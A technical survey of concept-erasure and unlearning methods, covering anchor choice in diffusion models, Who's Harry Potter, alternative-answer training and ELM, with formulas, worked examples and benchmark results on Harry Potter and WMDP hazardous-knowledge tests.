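Neither kind of target is better in every case. Concept ablation was much better at removing cartoon characters, while ESD was better at removing nudity. For single objects, the extra loss term reversed which method erased more, so training details can matter as much as the target.

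The two methods differ in what the user has to decide. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, point out that pushing a concept away does not control where it ends up. Erasing "Barack Obama" might also weaken "person" or "man" and so spoil pictures of Will Smith. An anchor limits this drift, but the user has to choose one, and "person", "African American" and "U.S. president" could all replace Obama. Someone could also abuse this choice. Kumari and colleagues mention that a person could remove Grumpy Cat and have the model draw Garfield instead.

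Chatthee and colleagues combine the two approaches inside the cross-attention layers. One loss term pushes the concept's internal vectors away from their original direction until their similarity to it falls below a set limit. Another penalises the model if the vectors lose more than 60% of their original similarity to the anchor. Each term switches off once its condition is met, which limits the size of the edit. When the method was used to erase nudity, its images for everyday captions differed from the original model's only about a tenth as much as ESD's did.

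### How the anchor affects the result

Kumari and colleagues called their method robust to the choice of anchor because "British Shorthair" and "Felidae", the cat family, both worked as replacements for Grumpy Cat. But both anchors are close to the original concept, so the test could not show what effect a distant anchor would have.

Bui and colleagues tried a wider range of seven replacements. They took 25 ImageNet classes in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles, and erased one class from each group with each replacement. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the least. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt. Apart from synonyms, close relatives preserved other concepts best. Examples are a Clumber spaniel for an English springer and a moving van for a garbage truck.

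The damage was mostly limited to related concepts. When Bui and colleagues erased "English springer" by replacing it with an empty prompt, the model got worse at drawing other dogs but not most vehicles and instruments. The exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", which got worse whichever concept they erased. The original model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time.

In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on ten concepts, changing only the type of anchor. The table shows how much a score for a concept's presence fell for the erased concept and for its neighbours.

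| Type of anchor | Example for "cat" | Drop for the erased concept | Drop for related concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | kitten | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Visually similar | tiger | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| General or empty | animal | 12.9% | 2.6% |
| Sibling | rabbit | 15.5% | 2.3% |
| Unrelated | airplane | 25.3% | 4.5% |

Sibling anchors, which are distinct members of the same category as the target concept, removed more of it than general anchors did and caused less damage. Unrelated anchors removed the most but also caused the most damage.

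A second test in the same paper used a classifier and gave a different ranking. Across nine objects, the classifier still recognised 35.6% of erased objects when the anchor was the unrelated word "ground", but only 0.5% when it was a sibling. For "cat", the figures were 92% with "ground" and zero with "dog". The difference between the two measures probably explains part of the reversal. A dog shares fur, ears and four legs with a cat, so replacing a cat with a dog lowers a graded score only a little, whereas a classifier that gives each image one label changes it from "cat" to "dog". An anchor's measured performance therefore depends partly on whether the test checks for the concept's name or its features.

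Replacing a concept with a general anchor can also damage the anchor. When Garg and Tiwari replaced the Starbucks logo with "logo", the model became worse at drawing logos in general. Yet *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which erases concepts from newer image models without training, uses the broader category as the anchor and turns to a sibling only when no clear category exists. The results of Bui and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues favour trying a sibling first.

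To erase nudity, Zhang and colleagues replaced the usual anchor, "a person wearing clothes", with far more specific ones, such as a gardener in overalls and long sleeves. With one editing method, this cut detections of exposed body parts from 75 to 15, compared with 647 in the unedited model. But images for everyday captions got worse, with FID rising from 25.8 to 31.6.

Choosing anchors by hand is laborious when there are many concepts to erase, so Bui and colleagues automated the search. During training, their method alternates between finding the anchor that maximises the sum of two errors and adjusting the model to reduce that sum. The first error is the gap between the student's prediction for the erased concept and the original model's prediction for the anchor. Searching for a large gap rules out synonyms. The second error is how much the edit has changed the model's prediction for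 the anchor, and searching for a large change favours close relatives of the erased concept. In the test with five erased objects, the classifier recognised the remaining objects in 73.6% of images, compared with 44.2% for ordinary concept ablation, and erasure was almost as complete.

Cartoon characters are harder because many have no natural sibling to use as an anchor. Li and colleagues instead learn an artificial word vector as the anchor, which produces pictures with the character's rough outline but not its details. Replacing "toy" or an empty prompt with this vector reduced recognition of the characters from 6.0% to 3.2% with concept ablation and from 36.0% to 13.6% with ESD-u. With MACE, another editing method, recognition rose from 9.0% to 17.5%, so an anchor that suits one algorithm may not suit another.

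Zhao and colleagues don't use a replacement. They split the concept's effect on the noise prediction into components, and alter only the component that changes with the wording but is stable from picture to picture. In their single-object test, their method left 9.4% of erased objects recognisable, slightly more than concept ablation with the extra loss term. But it kept 87.8% of the other objects recognisable, compared with 82.9% for that version of concept ablation.

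*TEA* (2026) keeps anchors but uses them only to mark the safe side of a boundary that the erased concept must cross. The anchors can therefore be the original prompts with the offending word deleted, and erasure still worked in a test with these anchors. Deleting the word does not always make a prompt safe, though, since "a woman taking a bath" is closely associated with nudity without naming it.

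## Who's Harry Potter: generic substitutes in text

Concept ablation replaces Grumpy Cat with an ordinary cat. The nearest counterpart in a language model replaces the next word of a Harry Potter novel with a word that would fit any story. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) tried this on Llama-2-7B Chat, an open model from Meta that could recall the novels in detail. The method, usually called WHP, took about one GPU-hour, whereas Meta used 184,000 to train the model.

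Eldan and Russinovich wanted to find what they call the generic prediction for every token in the books, which is what a model that had never trained on the books would predict. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions from the model they had and trained a student on the estimates.

Training on the books with the sign of the loss reversed, so that each correct prediction becomes less likely, has two problems. First, most tokens in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. If the text says "Hello. My name is Harry", reversed training mainly damages the model's grasp of the words "my name is". Second, where the plot does matter, making one answer less likely makes the next one more likely. When the original model has to name Harry Potter's best friends, it gives almost all its probability to "Ron" and "Hermione", so making "Ron" less likely just leads to "Hermione".

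### A dictionary of generic terms

The first source of generic predictions is a dictionary. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages from the books and had it list the names and expressions peculiar to them, with a generic substitute for each. This produced about 1,500 entries. "Harry" becomes "Jon", "Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" becomes "Skyball". (They call the original expressions anchor terms, whereas in concept ablation the anchor is the replacement.)

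A program then swaps the terms in a block of 512 tokens, runs the original model on the altered block and records its prediction at every position. The student trains on the unaltered block, with these predictions as its targets:

P_student(next token | original text) ≈ P_original(next token | swapped text)

Concept ablation does the same with noise predictions.

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and magic, so the student has to see the original names while learning unrelated continuations. If they had only exchanged the internal vectors for "Harry" and "Jon", anyone could have undone the change by writing "Jon" in the prompt and swapping the names back in the answer.

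### A fine-tuned model in place of a prompt

The second source is a copy of the model that Eldan and Russinovich trained further on the books, along with generated discussions and articles about them, about three million tokens in all. This reinforced model tends towards Harry Potter even without a cue. It continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, for example. If a token scores higher in the reinforced model than in the original (the baseline), it probably has something to do with the books. The rule for lowering such tokens is

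v_generic = v_baseline − α ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Here v stands for the logits, the scores that a language model converts into probabilities. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5.

Logits are log-probabilities up to a constant. Without the ReLU, the rule is therefore equivalent to

P_generic ∝ P_baseline × (P_baseline / P_reinforced)^α

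This is negative guidance, with α as the guidance strength. The reinforced model supplies the conditional prediction and the baseline the unconditional one, so fine-tuning replaces the prompt used in ESD. This requires an extra training run, but the reinforced model can learn far more detail about the books than a short prompt could convey.

Because of the ReLU, the rule can only lower scores. Tokens that are less likely under the reinforced model keep their original scores, which prevents runaway boosts to rare tokens. WHP also differs from ESD in using only the highest-scoring token as the target, not the full distribution.

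The rule alone is less effective when the preceding text contains the names to be erased. If that text mentions Harry Potter, both language models already predict "Ron", so the difference between them is small. The image version largely avoids this problem because its unconditional prediction comes from an empty prompt. For text, the dictionary fixes it by replacing the names in the baseline model's input. The invented logits below are for the text "Harry Potter's two best friends are", which becomes "Jon's two best friends are" after the swap.

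| Token | Baseline, original text | Reinforced, original text | Rule alone | Baseline, swapped text | Rule with swapped text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10 | 10.2 | 9 | 2 | −39 |
| Hermione | 9 | 9.8 | 5 | 1 | −43 |
| Sarah | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

With the rule alone, "Ron" is still the target. The combined method takes the baseline's logits from the swapped text and the reinforced model's logits from the original. The result for "Ron" is then 2 − 5 × (10.2 − 2) = −39, and "Sarah" becomes the target.

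### A passage token by token

Eldan and Russinovich use the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'" to explain a problem with the dictionary. The table gives plausible targets at four positions in the sentence.

| Student's input | Original model's input | Next word in the book | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry | Jon | went | went |
| Harry went up | Jon went up | to | to |
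| Harry went up to him and said, "Hi, my | Jon went up to him and said, "Hi, my | name | name |
| Harry went up to him and said, "Hi, my name is | Jon went up to him and said, "Hi, my name is | Harry | Jon |

The target at the first three positions is the book's own word, so training does not change how the model predicts ordinary English. The last target trains the student to have Harry introduce himself as Jon. Models trained this way did write inconsistent text.

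Eldan and Russinovich excluded a swapped term from the loss after its first appearance in a block, which removes the bad target in the last row. They also lowered the logits of substitutes for terms that had already appeared, to make "Jon" less likely in a passage about Harry.

In one passage from the training data, Hermione clutches at "Ron", and the finished target for that word is "her". Where the book names Harry as the speaker, the target is "Jack", although the dictionary replaces Harry with "Jon". The names can differ because the dictionary only changes the context, and the targets are the model's own predictions in that altered context. Elsewhere, the target for "Ravenclaw" is "the", and where the characters direct their "wands" into every corner, the target is "gaze".

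### What the original tests found

Eldan and Russinovich measured the model's familiarity with the books in two ways. First, GPT-4 graded the model's continuations of 300 prompts, weighting details unique to the books five times as heavily as typical themes such as wizards. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 after 120 training steps, with most of the drop in the first 20. Second, they averaged the total probability of book-specific next tokens over 30 prompts. This average fell from 0.244 to 0.006. After "Harry Potter studies", for example, the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to zero and that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%.

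General ability fell only slightly, with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, dropping from 57.7% to 55.7%. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model described him as a British actor, writer and director. It still produced a few details from the books, such as Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools.

The dictionary seems to account for most of the drop in familiarity. The logit rule alone never lowered familiarity enough and failed on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends. The dictionary alone could match the combined method's familiarity score, but it damaged general ability more, with a HellaSwag score of 54%.

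This reliance on names limits what the method can erase. Eldan and Russinovich warn that non-fiction has fewer distinctive terms and contains ideas that replacing terms may not remove. GPT-4's training data also included the Harry Potter books, which may have helped it build the dictionary, although in preliminary experiments it seemed able to extract terms from unfamiliar text too.

### What later tests found

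Eldan and Russinovich released the model and invited others to look for remaining knowledge. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, confirmed that its familiarity score was 77% lower than the original model's. But they suspected that the measure favored the method, because a model has to write words from the Harry Potter books to score highly, and WHP trains it not to write them.

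They therefore wrote 1,239 trivia questions. In the two-choice version, a model answers only "A" or "B", so it doesn't need the books' vocabulary. On these questions, the gap between WHP and the original model became small. On short-answer questions, WHP did better than the original. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations also picked out the right answers to easy questions equally well for both. So WHP differed from the original much more in how it continued stories than in what it could recall.

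Gandikota and colleagues expanded the quiz to four options when they tested ELM. WHP lowered accuracy from 66.4% to 58.6%, only about a fifth of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, while ELM lowered it to 38.3%. WHP also lost 3.9 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, half as much as it lost on Harry Potter, the subject it was supposed to erase.

Tests in other languages gave mixed results. When Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, the unlearned model's familiarity stayed below the original model's, though the original also did poorly in those languages. But *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that a model that had unlearned Harry Potter easily gave correct facts in response to direct questions in Russian, such as who Dumbledore was. The type of test may explain the difference, since direct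 questions also exposed more knowledge in English.

Some of the erased knowledge was easy to recover. Familiarity rose when Lynch and colleagues put the first few lines of the first book in the prompt, and fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the novels brought it close to the original model's level. The erasure also spread too far, reducing familiarity with four of five related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

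### Why substitutes are harder in text

In images, "cat" is an obvious replacement for Grumpy Cat, and one picture doesn't have to be consistent with the next. A hand-picked anchor can still bias the result, as *AutoAnchor* (2026) found for "Grumpy". Knowledge in text is harder to replace because its parts depend on one another. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025), which uses Harry Potter as its example, defines a concept as an entity together with every fact that has it as subject or object. A substitute for Harry Potter therefore needs a consistent set of new facts, including new friends, a new school and a new author.

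WHP's repairs keep names consistent within a block of 512 tokens, but it has no mechanism for making the targets in one block agree with those in another. The released model's answers contradict one another in the same way. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) lists one answer in which *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* is a mystery novel by Chris Moriarty, and another in which no book series called "Harry Potter" exists.

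Inconsistent substitutes can also interfere with training, according to Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*. They call a conflict explicit when, for example, one passage gives Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo. An implicit conflict appears only when facts are combined, as when independent changes to King's father and grandfather produce an impossible family.

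To measure the effect, Ye and colleagues computed how each training passage would change the model's weights. Nearly half of all pairs of false passages about the same person pushed the weights in conflicting directions, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages.

Ye and colleagues then built a consistent set. A language model changed the facts in a person's profile together, so if the birthplace became Beijing, the country became China. A program rejected any passage that did not match the new profile. Training on this set reduced accuracy on questions about the person to 38%, compared with 49% for the inconsistent set, with almost no extra damage to other knowledge. When one passage in ten came from the inconsistent set, accuracy on those questions stayed at 51%. They list WHP among the methods with conflicting substitutes but did not test it, and training on its single-token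 targets may have a different effect from training on whole false passages.

### Averaging over many substitutes

Another way to avoid contradictions is not to commit to any one substitute. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, do this with the names of people. To erase the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, they replace his name with each of 20 others, such as Paul Marston, and average the original model's predictions:

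P_teacher(next token) = (1/20) Σ P_original(next token | text with name i)

Their justification comes from causal inference. They treat what the model knows about Wattenbach as a hidden influence on both the text and its continuation, and remove it by averaging over the facts that he might have had instead:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_e P(y | x, e) P(e)

Here x is the text, y is the next token and e is one possible set of facts about him. Each substitute name stands for one of these sets, and WHP corresponds to using just one name.

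Liu and colleagues also change the name back in the original model's predictions. When the model predicts "Jon" after "my name is", they move that probability to "Harry", so the target becomes correct and can stay in the loss. Without this step, a student trained with "Donald Trump" as the substitute for Dany Robin gave Trump's birth name when asked for Robin's. They also instruct the original model to complete a passage about the substitute person, which helps when details left in the text conflict with the new name.

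Averaging flattens the predictions. If 20 names lead to 20 different predicted birthplaces, each gets little probability, and replies that the information is unavailable become more likely. In one comparison, the student gave such replies to 84% of questions about the erased people, compared with 49% for the researchers' version of WHP, which left out the reinforced model. With a single name and the other repairs, the rate was 82%, so averaging added little in that test. It helped more when the researchers erased only two people.

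Whether using many substitute names is better than using one depends on the goal. Liu and colleagues also used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, which let them train a comparison model that had never seen the erased authors. The single-name version resembled that model more closely, because a model that has never encountered an author still tends to guess with some confidence. One name is therefore better for Eldan and Russinovich's original question of what a model would predict if it had never seen the erased text, but using many names is better for avoiding fabricated answers.

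The substitutes also have to preserve what anyone could infer from the text. When Liu and colleagues erased an author's books, they replaced the title *Shale Stories* with *Slate Tales*, because someone who had never heard of the book could still guess from the title that it was about rock.

Their main test used 100 people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 2,000 views a month. They left out famous people because knowledge about them is spread over so many documents that removing it would damage the model. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the method works on a subject as widely discussed as Harry Potter.

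### Training on alternative answers

Later methods replace whole answers instead of individual terms. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, show the model a question with its true answer and ask it to write several plausible alternatives. They then train it with the loss

−(2/β) log σ( β log [π(alternative) / π₀(alternative)] − β log [π(true) / π₀(true)] )

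Here π is the probability that the student gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the alternative becomes more likely and the true answer less likely, relative to the original model. Using several alternatives keeps the student from becoming confident in any one false answer.

After this method (AltPO) erased a tenth of the authors in TOFU, the model scored 0.86 for sensible answers to questions about them, compared with 0.20 for a method that only suppresses the true answers. The model's score for general ability stayed at 0.62. *LUNE* (2025) uses a simpler variant that trains only low-rank adapters, using sentences that contradict a fact or promote an alternative.

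Models that write out their reasoning before answering need a further step, because the erased fact can appear in the reasoning even if the answer is different. In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) have the model invent an alternative answer and then write reasoning that leads to it. They train the model to favour this text over its current response, which they sample afresh in each round to catch new leaks. They prefer alternatives to refusals partly because a consistent refusal can reveal what was erased.

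But the good results on invented authors did not carry over to real people. Ye and colleagues applied several methods to 200 public figures. The original Llama-3-8B answered questions about these people with 92% accuracy. AltPO reduced this to 28%, but accuracy on unrelated questions also fell from 92% to 53%, a loss of 0.61 points for each point lost on the targets. The corresponding loss was 1.30 points for ordinary training on false passages and 0.28 for reversed training, but after reversed training the model still answered 47% of the target questions correctly.

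Training on false answers also made the models less truthful on other subjects. On HaluEval, a test of fabricated statements, the original model avoided fabrication 71% of the time. That rate fell to 45% with AltPO and 38% with training on false passages, compared with 66% for reversed training.

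## ELM: negative guidance carried over to a language model

Who's Harry Potter (WHP) fine-tunes a second model on the books and compares it with the original to identify the words that belong to them. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) makes a similar comparison using only the original model, by running it with different prompts, as Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) does for images. Gandikota and colleagues released ELM in October 2024 and published the final version at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. Two of ELM's four creators had also worked on ESD.

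On the project's website, Gandikota and colleagues describe the goal as a model that acts as if it had never heard of the concept. They require it to show no trace of the knowledge ("innocence"), keep its other abilities ("specificity") and still write fluently when asked about the concept ("seamlessness"). ESD had no separate training term for specificity or seamlessness, but ELM needed one for each.

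### From two prefixes to a target

ELM uses two prefixes. The first, c−, calls up the unwanted knowledge, as in "You are an expert in bioweapons". The second, c+, describes what should take its place, such as a novice in bioweapons. Since a language model contains an implicit classifier for any prefix, it can estimate how well a passage X fits each of them. ELM aims for a distribution that favours passages the original model would link to the novice over those it would link to the expert:

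P_erased(X) ∝ P(X) [P(c+|X) / P(c−|X)]^η

Bayes' rule gives P(c+|X) = P(X|c+) P(c+) / P(X), and the same holds for c−. In the ratio, P(X) cancels. The leftover factor P(c+) / P(c−) is the same for every passage, so it disappears into the ∝ sign:

P_erased(X) ∝ P(X) [P(X|c+) / P(X|c−)]^η

The model can compute every term on the right. Training applies the formula to one token at a time:

target(token) ∝ P(token) [P(token|c+) / P(token|c−)]^η

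Each probability here also depends on the passage so far. The bracket measures how much the next token changes the odds that a novice, rather than an expert, is writing. A token that is three times as likely after the novice prefix as after the expert prefix triples those odds, and at η = 1 it gets three times its original weight before rescaling.

At each position in a training passage, the frozen original model makes three predictions: one without a prefix, one with a novice prefix and one with an expert prefix. The formula combines them into a target. The student receives the same passage without a prefix, and a cross-entropy loss trains it to match the target.

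### The match with Erased Stable Diffusion

Taking logarithms turns ELM's target into a sum:

log target(token) = log P(token) + η [log P(token|c+) − log P(token|c−)] + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. If c+ is an empty prompt, P(token|c+) is simply P(token), and the target becomes

log P(token) − η [log P(token|c−) − log P(token)] + constant

The target that Gandikota and colleagues used in ESD, for a noisy image x_t, is

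ε(x_t) − η [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)]

ELM's formula matches ESD's term by term, with log-probabilities in place of noise predictions. A noise prediction is roughly −σ times the gradient of a log-probability. Every term has this factor of −σ, so it cancels. Taking the gradient also removes the constant, which is why ESD's formula has none.

ELM therefore extends ESD by one prompt. Like the anchor in concept ablation, c+ indicates what should replace the concept. But concept ablation copies the model's prediction for the anchor, while ELM uses the contrast between its predictions for two prompts. If c− is the empty prompt and η = 1, the target reduces to P(token|c+), the model's own prediction after a single prefix.

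Outside the formula, the two methods differ more:

| | Erased Stable Diffusion | ELM |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Images that the student generates | Existing passages about the concept |
| Student's input | Noisy image and the concept's prompt | Passage without a prefix |
| Loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Protection for other knowledge | Choice of layers | Choice of layers and a separate loss |
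| Guidance strength (η) | 1 to 10 | 500 |

### An example with three tokens

Suppose the text so far is "Harry's best friend is named" and only three tokens can follow. The table's first three numeric columns give made-up probabilities for the original model, and the last three give the targets calculated from them.

| Next token | No prefix | Expert | Novice | Target with empty c+, η = 1 | ELM target, η = 1 | ELM target, η = 500 |
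|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| John | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| a | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

At η = 1, the weight for "Ron" is 0.80 × 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.27. The weights for "John" and "a" are 1.13 and 0.31. Dividing each by their sum, 1.70, gives the target probabilities.

If an empty prompt replaces the novice prefix, as in ESD, "Ron" is still the most likely token, because the model already behaves much like a Harry Potter expert when it reads about Harry. WHP had the same problem with its baseline model and solved it by swapping the names in the text. ELM keeps the original text and uses the novice prefix to shift the prediction away from "Ron".

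### What a guidance strength of 500 does

Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500. If this is the exponent in the published formula, the target puts almost all its probability on one token. The ratio of novice to expert probability is 7.5 for "John" and 6.25 for "a". The first ratio is only 1.2 times the second, but raising both to the power of 500 makes "John" about 10^40 times as likely as "a".

At η = 500, the original probabilities also hardly matter. For example, the model might give a fourth token, "teapot", a probability of one in ten million both without a prefix and as an expert, and eight in ten million as a novice. Its novice-to-expert ratio would be 8, slightly higher than John's. The target would then make "teapot" about 70 million times as likely as "John", though a novice would almost never write it. The rare-token problem of negative guidance is therefore much worse at this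 setting.

ELM's target puts all its weight on the token that best distinguishes a novice from an expert, so it is misleading to say that ELM trains a model to predict what a novice would. The novice in the example divides its probability among three continuations and still gives "Ron" 30%. Because the target has all its weight on one token, the cross-entropy loss is the same as in ordinary training on that token. WHP also trains on a single token at each position, so the two methods are closer in practice than their formulas suggest, though they choose the token differently.

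Such a large η would not work for images. In the earlier ESD example, the teacher predicted 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At η = 500, the target would be 0.2 − 500 × 0.3 = −149.8, far outside the range of any real noise prediction. Token probabilities stay between zero and one, so a large η makes the target more one-sided without making the training errors very large.

Gandikota and colleagues chose 500 through experiments, which showed that lower values erased less and also did less harm to general ability. The student does not have to reach the target, since other loss terms oppose it and training changes only a small part of the model. At this strength, the formula may mainly set the direction in which training moves the student's predictions.

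### What erasure in text needed besides the formula

ELM needs passages about the concept as well as its name, whereas ESD needs only the name. Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 passages on biology, 1,000 on cybersecurity and 3,000 from the Harry Potter novels, each at most 700 characters long. A body of knowledge consists of many separate facts, each of which comes up only in the right context, while a painter's style shows in almost any of their pictures.

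*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) had a language model write textbook-style passages given only the name of a field. In tests of three methods, including ELM, erasure worked about as well with these passages as forget text as with passages selected by experts. A language model can thus supply its own material, much as an image model does, though in a separate step before training.

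The second addition is a loss on retain text, meaning passages that do not involve the concept. On these, the student has to keep the original model's predictions:

L_retain = cross-entropy between P_student(X) and P_original(X)

A language model uses the same weights for nearly everything it writes, and the forget passages are mostly ordinary English, so training the model strongly against those passages would affect much more than the concept.

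Third, ELM trains low-rank adapters on a few early layers, which are layers 4 to 7 in Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with about seven billion parameters. Earlier research had found that models store much of their factual knowledge in their early and middle layers, and in Gandikota and colleagues' tests, changing early layers erased more than changing late ones. The adapters' rank made no clear difference, so the team chose a rank of 4. The released adapter, Bau Lab's *elm-zephyr-7b-beta*, is a 5.25 MB file, which at four bytes per number holds about 1.3 million numbers, less than 0.02% of the model's parameter count. With it, the model goes from fairly knowledgeable about hazardous biology to little better than guessing.

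### Why erased text can turn into gibberish

The fourth addition deals with a problem specific to text. After ESD erases a concept, asking for it usually produces something like an unprompted picture, which is still coherent. The sampler can also repair an odd prediction over its around 50 steps, because each step starts from the whole image.

A language model has neither advantage. A question about viruses already contains the concept, so the model cannot simply fall back on what it would write without a prompt. It also cannot go back and change a token, so a strange word stays in the context and makes another strange word more likely.

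The training data probably adds to the problem. ESD trains the student on partly denoised images that the student itself generated, so it learns to continue from its own output. ELM's erasing loss uses existing passages. It sets a target for the next token after several lines of correct expert prose, but that token is never added to the passage, so the next target again follows the original wording. During generation, the student has to continue from the unusual token it has produced, which the erasing loss has not trained it to do.

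The fluency loss supplies this practice. It works in three steps:

1. The program takes a prompt about the concept and adds a stock sentence, in varying words, which calls the subject harmful and suggests talking about something more fun.
2. The original model continues the text, choosing each token with the erasing formula. The program uses the newly generated tokens as positive context and does not count them as text about the concept.
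3. The student reads the whole sequence and trains on the newly generated part, with the erasing formula again supplying the targets.

The full loss is a weighted sum of the erasing, retain and fluency terms, and the weights need tuning. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* tried retain weights from 0.1 to 10 and erasing weights from 0.1 to 5 for each set of forget text.

The stock sentence fits poorly with the stated goal, because a model that had never learned about a pathogen would have no basis for calling it harmful. Gandikota and colleagues write that the ideal is a model that never encountered the concept, and they present the change of subject as an additional behaviour that users can reconfigure.

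### Results on hazardous knowledge

The main test was WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Gandikota and colleagues erased the biology and cybersecurity parts of this knowledge from four models and used MMLU to measure general knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after erasure.

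| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 → 28.7 | 44.3 → 26.4 | 59.7 → 55.4 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 71.2 → 33.3 | 45.3 → 26.6 | 62.1 → 57.2 |

After erasure, scores were near random in cybersecurity, but in biology the two Llama models stayed 7 to 8 points above guessing, although the paper describes the scores in both subjects as near random. Zephyr-7B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, both trained to follow instructions, lost about 2 points on MMLU, while the other two models lost 4 to 5. One possible reason is that a prefix such as "You are an expert" has a cleaner effect on instruction-trained models.

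The averages also obscure some damage to knowledge close to the erased subjects. Scores fell on MMLU questions about related but harmless topics, which Gandikota and colleagues list as a limitation of the method. Erasing concepts from image models similarly harms related concepts.

"Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models" compares ELM on Zephyr-7B with two methods that change a model's internal activations. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the activations on forget text towards a random vector. RepNoise combines reversed training with training that makes the activations resemble random noise. The comparison measures fluency by the perplexity that a different model, Llama3.1-8B, assigns to the erased model's answers to WMDP questions. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

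| Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| RepNoise | 29.7 | 37.7 | 53.3 | 25.0 |
| ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |

ELM erased about as much as RMU and kept slightly less general knowledge. Its advantage over RMU is in perplexity, shown in the last column, so the case for its more elaborate target depends heavily on how well perplexity measures fluency.

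*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used ELM as a baseline. On the smaller model Qwen2.5-3B, ELM left accuracy at 32.3% in biology and 30.1% in cybersecurity, compared with 36.7% and 37.4% for reversed training, and it preserved general ability better. The ELM scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are identical to those in the original ELM paper, so only the Qwen result looks like independent evidence.

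### Results on Harry Potter

ELM beat WHP on the Harry Potter quiz, lowering the model's score to 38.3%, about two thirds of the way from the original score to the score expected from guessing. The MMLU score fell only from 47.0% to 45.3%, and the model's answers remained about as predictable as the original model's.

This result is still clearly weaker than the one for hazardous biology. The difference could be because the novels and discussion of them are very widespread in training data, or because the 3,000 passages came only from the books themselves. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

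RMU did worse than ELM on this task, leaving accuracy at 51.0%, but the comparison is not conclusive. Gandikota and colleagues trained RMU on a different copy of the Harry Potter text because it did much worse with the copy they used for ELM. They also say that a wider search for settings might improve RMU's results.

### What each part of the loss contributes

Gandikota and colleagues removed the loss terms one at a time to find out which parts matter. They also replaced the erasing target with random vectors, and replaced the generated text in the fluency loss with random Wikipedia excerpts.

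| Version, on Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 11.0 |
| No erasing loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Random erasing target | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 10.9 |
| Random fluency text | 29.8 | 30.0 | 56.6 | 13.1 |
| Both random | 51.3 | 30.6 | 58.4 | 9.5 |

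Without the retain loss, the model's accuracy fell to chance on everything, including MMLU. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability graded by GPT-4o, dropped from 7.1 to 1.2. A low WMDP score is therefore easy to get if the model doesn't have to keep its other abilities.

Removing the erasing loss left the biology score at its original level, even though the fluency loss uses the same formula. Training a model to change the subject in conversation evidently does not stop it from choosing the right answer on a multiple-choice test. Removing the fluency loss slightly improved erasure but made the answers worse. When asked about two families of viruses, this version produced little except dots.

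The random target is the most informative test of ELM's central idea. If the contrast between novice and expert erases the knowledge, random vectors should not erase it. In biology they mostly failed to, lowering accuracy by 6.5 points compared with 34.7 for the full method. In cybersecurity, random vectors lowered accuracy by 15.6 points and the full method by 17.1, so they produced about nine tenths of the full method's effect.

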